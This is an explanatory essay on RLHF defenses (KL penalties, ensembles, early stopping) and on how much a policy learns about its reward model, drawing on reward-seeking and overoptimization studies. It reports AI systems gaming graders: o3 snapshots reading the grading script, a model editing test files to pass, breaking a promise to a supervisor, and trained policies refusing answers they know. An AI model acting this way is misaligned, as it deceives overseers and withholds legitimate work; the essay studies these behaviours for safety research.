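# KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and early stopping as limits on probing a reward model

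## What does it mean for a policy to probe a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it, with other techniques, to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. The reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to give any answer a score. The policy is the language model being trained. It writes answers, and an algorithm uses the scores to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some systems get the scores from a second language model acting as a judge, or from an answer key, instead of a reward model. Anything that scores answers in training is called a grader.

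During training, the reward model scores a very large number of the policy's answers. Each score carries a little information about how the reward model works and, if people trained it, about those people. A policy probes the reward model when it gains information from these scores. It can do this without intending to, because the scores change the policy whether or not it represents the reward model.

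### From comparisons to scores

Writing ideal answers is slow and expensive, and there is no single right answer for a quality such as tone. Developers therefore ask annotators to compare two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a public collection of human ratings. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and suggested checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the longer reply.

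The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1.5 gives 82%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. The loss is 0.20 if the model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 points higher than the other answer, and 1.70 if it scores it 1.5 points lower, which leads to a larger correction.

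The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to others. The comparison also doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer. The Ramaphosa answer was right, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the annotator's click doesn't show which of these mattered. In the simplest case that Liu and colleagues treat, the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between winners and losers. Features that tend to distinguish winners gain weight, so the reward model picks up annotators' fondness for long or hedged answers in the same way as their respect for the truth.

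### Training on the scores

Next, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The policy receives only a score for each answer, not the reward model's weights or the annotators' comparisons.

Developers track how far this moves the policy from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Their measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

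KL = Σ π(y) · ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to answer y. It is the average log-ratio of the two, taken over the policy's own answers. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats (0.53 bits). If the policy always gave A, it would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is exactly one bit.

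KL divergence depends heavily on the reference policy. If the reference gave A only once in a hundred times, a policy that always gave A would be 4.6 nats away from it. Dropping a rare answer changes the KL divergence much less than always giving one. A policy that stops giving an answer the reference gave once in a hundred times, and keeps its other answers in the same proportions, moves by only 0.01 nats.

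### Overoptimization and the defenses against it

A reward model fitted to limited data has errors, and a policy trained against it for long enough will produce outputs that it scores too highly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as examples long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality it is meant to measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it almost identically. Lambert explains that it differs from ordinary overfitting because the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but the measure itself is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward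 Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by using one large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training policies against smaller imitations of it.

Five kinds of defense recur in the literature.

A KL penalty subtracts from each answer's score β times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, so each nat of divergence lowers the average score by β. In the example above, if A scores one point more than B, moving from 50% to 90% A raises the average reward by 0.4 points and incurs a penalty of 0.37β. The net result is a gain of 0.03 points at β = 1 and a loss of 0.34 at β = 2. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use such a penalty, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large-scale training for reasoning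 that works without one.

An ensemble replaces the single reward model with several. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data from different random seeds. In one variant, they rewarded the policy with the average score minus a multiple of the variance, to penalize uncertainty. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 have an average of 3 and a variance of 4, so with a weight of 0.5 on the variance the reward drops to 1, and the policy no longer benefits from an answer that only one faulty model overrates.

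Early stopping ends the run before true quality starts to fall, or returns to a version saved before it fell. Finding that point requires an independent check on quality, such as fresh human ratings.

Constrained optimization limits scores that ordinary training would maximize. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) uses several reward models and keeps each one's score within the range where it is a useful guide. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) finds the edge of that range by first training policies with no KL penalty and plotting the result against a gold model. Safe RLHF, another version described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping the average score from a separate model of harm below a limit.

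Refreshing means retraining the reward model during the run. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) therefore generate new pairs of answers with the latest policy, collect new preferences on them, train a new reward model and optimize again. In an early large-scale case at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated the policy and the reward model roughly every week with new judgments from crowdworkers.

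### Why ask what the policy learns about its graders

The designers of these methods wanted to protect the quality of the answers. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues judge success by the gold model's score, plotted against KL divergence. That score doesn't measure how much the policy learns about its reward model. If a reward model captured its annotators' preferences without error, for example, a policy could train against it forever with no overoptimization, and might end up with a very detailed picture of those annotators.

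That picture would be of particular annotators. Bai and colleagues chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" and let their crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". Annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues, so a reward model learns a blend of the annotators' tastes and mistakes. Automated graders have blind spots too. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a language-model judge that rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states.

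Some researchers would like advanced AI systems to model people as little as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged caution about designs that rely on models of people and called for more work on alternatives. Part of the worry is that a system that understands people well is close to being able to manipulate them. For an overseer looking inside the system, telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people looks easier than telling honest uses of that understanding from manipulative ones, which may not be possible.

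The usual reply is that how much a system models people depends far more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A sales assistant needs a model of its customers however it was trained, while a physics system might learn from human ratings and pick up little about the raters. This seems right for ratings of results, since a correct number is correct whoever marks it, but less right for ratings of reasoning, manner or tone, where the standard does not exist apart from the people who apply it. Conversational assistants are rated mostly on these qualities. They have also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before RLHF begins, and no limit on probing could remove the general knowledge of people they gain from it. At most, a limit could keep them from learning the tastes and errors of their particular graders during RLHF.

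### Four senses of probing

Whether a defense limits probing depends on which of four quantities one has in mind.

*Coverage* is the set of answers that the reward model scores. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores only answers the policy writes, so its errors on other answers go undiscovered. An answer with a one-in-a-million probability has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples.

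*Yield* is the information that the policy's answers gain from the reward model's scores. Scoring the same answer again with a fixed reward model adds nothing new. An "accept" or "reject" verdict carries at most one bit, and a grader that accepts everything provides no information, so yield can be low even when coverage is broad.

*Retention* is how much of that information remains in the policy's weights. Every update mixes many scores, and later updates can overwrite earlier ones.

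*Expression* is how much shows in the policy's answers or can guide its behavior, including behavior on prompts that nobody thought to test.

Leakage is what an outsider could recover about the reward model. It depends on retention if the outsider has the policy's weights, and on expression if the outsider sees only the policy's answers.

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that the weights cannot acquire more information about the reward model than the returned scores contain. If the reward model plays no part once training ends, the answers cannot reveal more about it than the weights contain. A cap on yield therefore also caps retention and expression, and a cap on retention also caps expression, but a cap on expression does not limit yield or retention.

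The qualification about the reward model's later role matters in best-of-n sampling, a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Coverage can be very large. Retention is zero because no weights change, but the reward model's scores still determine which answer the user reads. KL divergence tracks coverage only loosely here. The divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is, by the standard formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. When Gao and colleagues increased n from 1,000 to 60,000, it rose only from about 6 nats to about 10.

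An experiment by Yue and Vance showed that a model can retain knowledge it no longer expresses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with the judge mentioned above as grader. Afterwards it declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused. The hidden knowledge was about geography rather than the judge, but a test of ordinary answers alone would miss stored information about a grader for the same reason.

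KL divergence is normally averaged over prompts, which can also hide large changes in behavior on a few of them. If a policy switches completely to an answer it used to give one time in a hundred, but does so on only one prompt in a thousand, the average rises by less than 0.005 nats. Gao and colleagues warn that small, targeted changes could alter behavior substantially while adding little KL, and that other changes could add KL without affecting either reward.

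The designs of the five defenses suggest where each one acts, though this is inferred, not measured. A KL penalty acts on the probabilities of answers, and so on expression. It narrows coverage only because the policy submits its own samples, and the reward model still scores each of those in full. Early stopping reduces the number of scored answers, so it acts at the start of the chain. A cap on the reward need not reduce that number, since a policy held at the cap can keep submitting answers. An ensemble changes the yield, because the scores now reflect a blend of several models and, with an uncertainty penalty, also where those models disagree. Refreshing the reward model may work in the opposite direction from the other defenses, because each new round adds human judgments of exactly the answers the policy has most recently learned to give.

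## What do trained models pick up from the graders that score them?

Judging a defense requires knowing what a policy learns from its grader in ordinary training. The most detailed evidence comes from Yue and Vance, whose model, described above as a case of hidden knowledge, would no longer name Rome. They completed 814 training runs to find out which parts of a grader's judgment carry over to questions the policy never trained on. Nearly all the runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.2, so the results describe what the policy learns with one of the five defenses already in place.

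### An answer-or-abstain experiment

The policies were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each read a short factual question and either answered it or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

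Each run used 750 training questions and 120 steps. At every step the policy wrote eight replies to each of 32 questions, for a total of 30,720 scored replies per run. Training then raised the probability of replies that scored above the average of their group of eight. Suppose five replies say "Vienna" and three say "I don't know". If the grader accepts Vienna, the group average is 0.81 and Vienna becomes more likely. If the grader rejects it, the average is 0.19 and "I don't know" becomes more likely.

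Some runs used an answer key as the grader. Others used one of five open language-model judges about as large as the policies, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or a judge that could see the correct answer. Yue and Vance also built graders with errors they placed by hand.

A judge gives each answer a probability of being correct and accepts it above some threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter settings, the strictest of which accepted only 35% of answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and a grader accepts a smaller share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones, however much it knows. Llama's answers to one set of questions were right 83% of the time, so a grader that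 accepts 35% of them must reject at least 58% of the right answers, and which ones it rejects depends on the judge's leanings.

### Verdicts on single answers

A policy trained with a lenient judge learns the wrong answers that the judge accepts, but almost only for the questions it was trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

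The cleanest test used a grader with no pattern to find. It accepted a fixed 35% of all possible pairs of question and wrong answer, selected by a hash function, which turns text into an effectively random number. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the wrong answers that policies trained with it gave to training questions, but 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance.

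The policies had therefore stored individual verdicts, which could be recovered by asking the training questions again. Some wrong answers appeared in only 2 to 7 of the untrained policy's 32 tries. When the grader accepted such an answer, it became the trained policy's final answer in 26% of cases for Qwen and 21% for Llama, compared with 0.5% when the grader did not accept it. By Bayes' rule, someone who knew the training questions and saw the policy give such an answer could be about 96% sure that the grader had accepted it, up from 35% beforehand. Yue and Vance do not make this calculation, but it suggests that single verdicts can leak heavily on the training questions and hardly at all elsewhere.

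Correct verdicts did not carry over to new questions any better. Yue and Vance tested whether a grader that knows the answers teaches a policy which of its own answers to trust. As a baseline, they sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained policy and had it abstain where the samples agreed least, exactly as often as the trained policy abstained. On a scale of 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 point above it, but neither lead was statistically distinguishable from zero.

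Training with these three graders turned 1.5 to 2.0 answers in a hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Much of that change did not depend on outside information from the graders, since training with a grader that used only a vote among the policy's own earlier answers also produced a good deal of it. The graders' outside information accounted for the remaining 0.4 to 1.2 points, or about one corrected answer in a hundred.

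### Doubts about a kind of question

The results for whole categories were very different. Yue and Vance wrote a test on the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day ones. None of these capitals appeared in the training questions. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 of the others. At the strictest setting, four judges accepted 13–45% of the policies' correct answers about former states and 54–92% of those about present-day states. Llama policies trained with these judges refused to answer 89–98% of the former-state questions that Llama had answered correctly before training, but 1–6% of the present-day ones. Qwen policies refused 53–82% of the former-state questions.

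The judges' strictness explains part of this. Yue and Vance graded with the answer key and added random rejections until the policies trained on those grades abstained as often as the policies trained on the judges' grades. Llama still lost 50% of the former-state capitals, and Qwen lost 19%. The rest of the effect came from which answers the judges rejected.

To show this, they replaced the judge in training with a fixed list of one judge's rejections on the 750 training questions. They changed by hand only the verdicts on the twelve questions about capitals of former states that the policy answered correctly. They trained two runs of each policy on each version of the list.

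| Rejected, of the twelve | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% |
| Four | 85% | 41% |
| Eight | 91% | 81% |
| All | 97% | 76% |

Four verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make Llama give up most of a category it knew well. The first row is less certain than the others. Yue and Vance had expected Llama to refuse at most 25% of the capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, but the 31% comes from two runs that differed widely, at 9% and 54%. A repeat with a more lenient list and three Llama runs per condition gave a clearer result. Refusals rose from 5% with all twelve accepted to 90% with all twelve rejected, while the policies abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary new questions.

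What a policy learns about one category also depends on how the grader treats related categories. When a list rejected other whole types of question but no capitals, policies abstained on about two-thirds of new questions but still named nearly every former-state capital. When a list rejected many capitals of both former and present-day states, Llama mostly stopped naming either kind. Policies distinguished sharply between the two kinds only when the grader rejected former-state capitals and accepted present-day ones.

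The policies also refused many former-state capitals that their own judges would have accepted, 62–95% of them for Llama and 31–58% for Qwen. One judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. The Llama policy it trained refused 89% and 5%, respectively, so it separated the two groups much more sharply than the judge did. Overall, though, Qwen usually refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge rejected, and at a more lenient setting, a judge that rejected 44% of Llama's former-state answers produced a policy that refused 7%.

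Someone who saw only these refusals could therefore tell which way a judge leaned, but would badly misjudge how far and why. The judge that led Llama to stop naming Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic had given that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, but rejected it because the strict setting required more than 0.98. Llama picked up a side effect of the threshold, and its "I don't know" greatly overstates the judge's uncertainty.

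However, some of what a model picks up is specific to one judge. Yue and Vance compared pairs of judges on correct answers that one rejected and the other accepted. In 43 of 44 pairs, the policy trained by the rejecting judge refused such answers more often on new questions. All the judges shared many doubts, so a majority vote of five removed the category just as a single judge did.

The usual summary numbers are similar for both groups of policies. At the strictest setting, those trained with judges refused to give known answers to 25.5 of every hundred new questions, and those trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. Only a breakdown by kind of question shows that one group refused most of the known answers in one category.

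When a grader wrongly rejects answers of every kind, the policy may stop answering altogether. On one dataset the answer key was a crude text match that rejected 37–39% of right answers, and four of six Qwen runs ended in "I don't know" to every question, despite the KL penalty. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) gives a reason why the penalty can fail here. It treats the choice to answer as a switch with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and v is a number the policy learns. If v₀ is the reference policy's value, the penalty pulls v back toward v₀ in proportion to σ′(v)(v − v₀), and σ′(v) shrinks toward zero as answering becomes rare. If the reference policy answers 95% of the time, the pull is about 0.74 when the trained policy answers half the time. It falls to about 0.05 when the trained policy answers less than 1% of the time, although the policy is then much further from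 the reference. The reward's push back toward answering is also multiplied by σ′(v). In Yue and Vance's set-up, a policy that says "I don't know" in all eight replies gets eight equal rewards, so the rewards cannot move it.

### Why categories and forms carry over

The form of an answer behaves like a category. Models trained with a grader that accepted wrong answers if they were long enough gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance make these effects comparable by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

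| What the verdicts followed | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| A hash of question and answer | 0.01 |
| A random half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
| The wrong answers one judge accepted | 0.09 |
| A strict judge's own rejections | 0.17–0.27 |
| The length of the answer | 0.67 |
| The type of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The order depends on what information the policy has. On a new question, it has no grader, only the question, its own draft answer and its confidence. It can detect that a question is about a former state, or that its answer is long, and apply what it learned. It can't compute a hash, so it can exploit the hash grader only by memorizing verdicts one at a time.

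Policies memorized wrong answers when questions were repeated, but repetition hardly affected their learning of categories. A strict judge's pattern of refusals was about as strong in policies that saw 3,840 questions once as in policies that saw 750 questions about five times. This would be expected if every question about a former state is practice for the same rule.

The category effect also occurs with graders other than language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on another property of the answer, such as a keyword. Random errors weaken the training signal but do not change its direction. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong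 one 0.1, so the advantage of being right falls from 1 to 0.7. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that these errors could slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their type, so the overall error rate is not enough to predict the outcome.

This division needs one refinement, because a learned exploit generalizes only if the policy can detect the property behind the grader's error in new cases. Yue and Vance's hash grader made systematic errors, since it always gave the same wrong answer the same verdict, and policies learned to exploit them on the training questions. The exploits did not carry over to new questions because no visible feature marked the errors. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports a similar result in a very different task. A model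 rewarded for complying with requests written in one recognizable style also complied with unseen requests in that style, but its compliance with most other requests hardly increased.

The scoring rule may explain why a judge's moderate leaning becomes near-absolute in the trained model. "I don't know" earns 0.5, so a policy that can tell only that a question concerns a former state scores best by refusing all such questions if the grader accepts less than half of its answers to them, and by answering them all otherwise. The training set held 17 questions about former states, of which Llama got twelve right. A judge that rejects four of those twelve accepts at most about 8 of 17, just under half, and refusals jumped at that point. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers, and it must be incomplete, because Yue and Vance tested an expected-reward rule with no adjustable constants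 and it failed to explain the differences between judges.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond short factual questions. Yue and Vance found one more lost category, questions of the form "In what country is X?", where Llama policies trained on the judges' grades refused to give 83% of the answers they had been sure of, compared with 42% under random rejections and 3% under the answer key. They looked for the same effect in open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster by category, so there was no pattern to train on. Annotators' tastes in tone or caution seem to concern visible features of an answer, so they should pass from graders to policies, but the evidence for that is so far indirect.

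### Absorbing a bias and holding a belief

A policy that refuses to name the capitals of former states has absorbed a bias from its grader, but it may contain no representation of the grader itself. A policy holds a belief about its grader if it represents what the grader rewards and can use this to decide what to do. The two kinds of policy can look identical in training but behave differently when the grader changes, or when the policy comes to think it has. After learning that graders now accept such answers, a policy with only the absorbed habit would keep refusing, while one acting on a belief about the grader might start naming capitals again.

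Yue and Vance did not run that test, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran one on the same principle in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs and observing the model's behavior.

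They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer the longer for-loops. In the other copy's documents the preferences are the other way round. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model acting on it, so imitation can't explain the results. Both copies then do ordinary coding tasks. The measure is

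gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader is said to want them) − (rate when users are said to want them).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents include an opposing party because, when early versions described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Putting the grader's wishes in the prompt doesn't work reliably either, because capable models often recognize the set-up as a test.

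To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and then tried to tell which was which. One was trained to please the grader, one the users, and one the leadership. They succeeded with all three on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader instead. They attribute this to weak training of that version and a leaning already present in gpt-oss-120b.

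They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late snapshots, whichever party they compared it with. Gaps between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete the work only by breaking the promise. The late snapshot broke it 87% of the time after documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after documents in which these preferences were reversed. The early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The gap in log-odds is about 4.2 for the late snapshot and 0.7 for the early one. Højmark and colleagues prefer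 this scale for their coding results because it doesn't flatten out near 0% and 100%. A second task, which gives the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not create that dishonesty. Most of the change came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. The early snapshot became more honest under both sets of documents, perhaps because both repeatedly mentioned honesty and promises.

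Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passes coding tests by editing the test files. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, this version had an average gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's gap from 2 points to 15.

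In all these experiments, the models got their beliefs about the grader from documents that the researchers wrote. The results show that models act on such beliefs, and that o3 did so more as its training went on, but they do not show that o3 acquired any belief about its real graders by being scored. The increase in o3 might also have another cause, such as later snapshots absorbing documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none adequate, and the gaps between the other parties, which changed much less during training, also count against better absorption. Still, the evidence for the increase comes from a single training run.

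The results make leakage matter more, because a policy that acts on beliefs about graders can use new information in situations that training never covered, whereas one that has only absorbed a bias will repeat it. A policy can also get this information from outside the scores. Some o3 snapshots searched their working environment for the grading script and read it, and limiting what the scores reveal would not prevent this.

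### Do models form such beliefs while being scored?

Some evidence suggests that models learn to think about how they are graded, with no documents involved. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes what o3 wrote in its reasoning during the same phase of training. As training went on, the model speculated more often about how something outside the scenario might be checking or rewarding it, and considered a wider range of possibilities. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, which also appeared where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

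A model's ideas about its grader are guesses and can be wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya count reasoning about a grader whether or not it is accurate, such as when a model correctly recognizes an alignment test but concludes that it will be rewarded for following every instruction. A model that speculates more about graders therefore does not necessarily know more about a particular one. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of its thinking. In one task, reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% of samples late in this phase to 2.7% in the released model, and they could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

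Measuring models' internal activity partly avoids that problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary for a wider audience by Højmark and colleagues, cites Anthropic's report that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that internal representations distinguished easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones, and that the distinction grew over training. When its researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model earned less reward. Of all these findings, this last one comes closest to showing that a policy learns something true and useful about how it is scored. It does not show how detailed that knowledge is, or whether any defense reduces it.

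No published experiment appears to have directly measured how much a policy learns about its reward model with and without a defense. Yue and Vance trained some policies without a KL penalty, but they counted how many answers changed rather than measuring what the policies learned about the reward model.

The tools for such an experiment exist. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) trained language models against a known reward model for toxic text, then estimated that reward model from the trained policies using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. *IR³* (2026) also trained a new policy on the reconstructed reward. The new policy achieved 96–99% of the original policy's improvement, and the KL divergence between the two was only 0.02 to 0.03. A trained policy can evidently reveal enough about its reward to train another one like it, though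 a reconstruction could achieve this and still miss errors in rare cases. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) used simple classifiers to predict the feedback signal from a fine-tuned model's internal activity.

A direct test would train copies of one policy against one reward model with different values of β, or against an ensemble, and apply the same reconstruction to each copy. It would then measure how well each reconstruction predicts the reward model's scores on answers not used in training. The reference policy would need the same procedure, because even a model that has never been trained against a grader can be used to predict a good deal about it. For example, Yue and Vance tried to forecast which new questions a policy would refuse after training, using only its internal activity before training. A forecast fitted to the judge's verdicts ranked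 a refused question above an answered one 93% of the time, compared with 90% for a forecast that used no data from the judge.

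## Does stopping training early, or capping the reward, limit what gets through?

The scores a policy receives limit how much it can learn about its grader, and that limit can be calculated in bits. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy's weights using one number per answer, so stopping early gives the policy fewer numbers to learn from.

### Counting the bits

The policy writes each answer from its current weights plus chance, so an answer contains nothing about the grader that earlier scores had not already put into the weights. All new information arrives with the scores. For k scored answers with rewards R₁ to R_k, the chain rule of information theory then gives

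information gained about the grader ≤ H(R₁) + H(R₂) + … + H(R_k),

where H is the entropy of a reward, the average number of bits it takes to record it. An accept-or-reject reward has an entropy of at most one bit. The bound is a theorem and holds for every learning algorithm, as long as the policy has no other route to the grader, such as a grading script it can open.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this reasoning to real training runs. In one experiment, a model wrote 32 solutions to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per solution, the run supplied at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. Those 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte.

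The study used these figures to predict that a very small update could hold everything reinforcement learning teaches. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits in the mathematics run, and in the experiments it learned as well as full training. Limited storage therefore won't protect a grader, and any limit on what the policy learns has to come from the scores.

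Yue and Vance trained models to answer or abstain in runs of 30,720 scored replies each, so the bound for each run is under 4 kilobytes. The real figure must be lower, because repeated answers and replies of "I don't know" reveal nothing new. If the 41 or so replies to each training question contained four different answers, each question supplied at most 4 bits, and all 750 together at most 3,000. Training on a frozen copy of one judge's verdicts gave the same results as training with the live judge, so the verdicts alone account for what those policies learned.

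### What raises or lowers the budget

The entropy of a yes-or-no reward depends on how often the reward is yes. For groups of eight answers, a common size in training, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates 1 bit per answer when four succeed, 0.81 when two or six do, and 0.54 when one or seven do. A group in which every answer succeeds provides no information.

Early stopping limits probing less than the number of answers it removes would suggest. As a policy's acceptance rate rises above 50%, each verdict becomes more predictable and gives less information about the grader. If acceptance rises from 50% to 95% over a run, a verdict carries 1 bit at the start and 0.29 bits at the end. Stopping halfway therefore removes half the answers but less than half the information. Developers who choose tasks to keep the success rate near 50%, because training is most efficient there, also keep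 the information from each verdict near its maximum.

Other features of training change the budget too:

| Feature | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|
| Graded scores | With 16 equally likely levels, each score carries 4 bits, and the mathematics run's limit rises to 1.28 million |
| A verdict on every step | An answer with 20 separately marked steps can carry 20 bits |
| Written comments | A 50-token comment from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in theory carry about 830 bits |
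| Predictable verdicts | A verdict that the policy could already forecast with 90% confidence carries 0.47 bits |

Per-token numbers raise the budget only if the grader produces them. The values PPO assigns to each token don't raise it, because PPO computes them from the same final scores. The KL term doesn't raise it either, because it depends only on the policy and the reference policy.

Written comments carry far more information than the other channels. In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a single score an information bottleneck, because solutions with different mistakes can receive the same score. They trained a second model to comment on each step of a solution, and put its comments in the policy's prompt when the policy retried a problem it had got wrong. The policy then made progress on problems it had never solved, where every score had been zero and so the scores alone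 gave it nothing to learn from.

Group normalization compares each answer's score with its group's average. This reduces the information about the grader that reaches the policy, because the comparison removes any sign of whether the group as a whole scored well. If a grader accepts 95% of answers, two-thirds of groups of eight get the same verdict on every answer, and those groups don't change the weights.

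Some of the remaining variation is noise. In tasks with several turns, a reward at the end can depend on what happens long after the action being trained. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of attempts in which the model correctly declined to act every time while a tool was missing, yet the rewards varied between 0 and 1. To separate the effect of an action from the effect of what follows, the paper's method holds the action fixed and reruns everything after it. Training on the turn where the action made more difference to the reward raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, while training on the other turn lowered it to 9.5%. The entropy of the rewards would not have shown which turn to train on.

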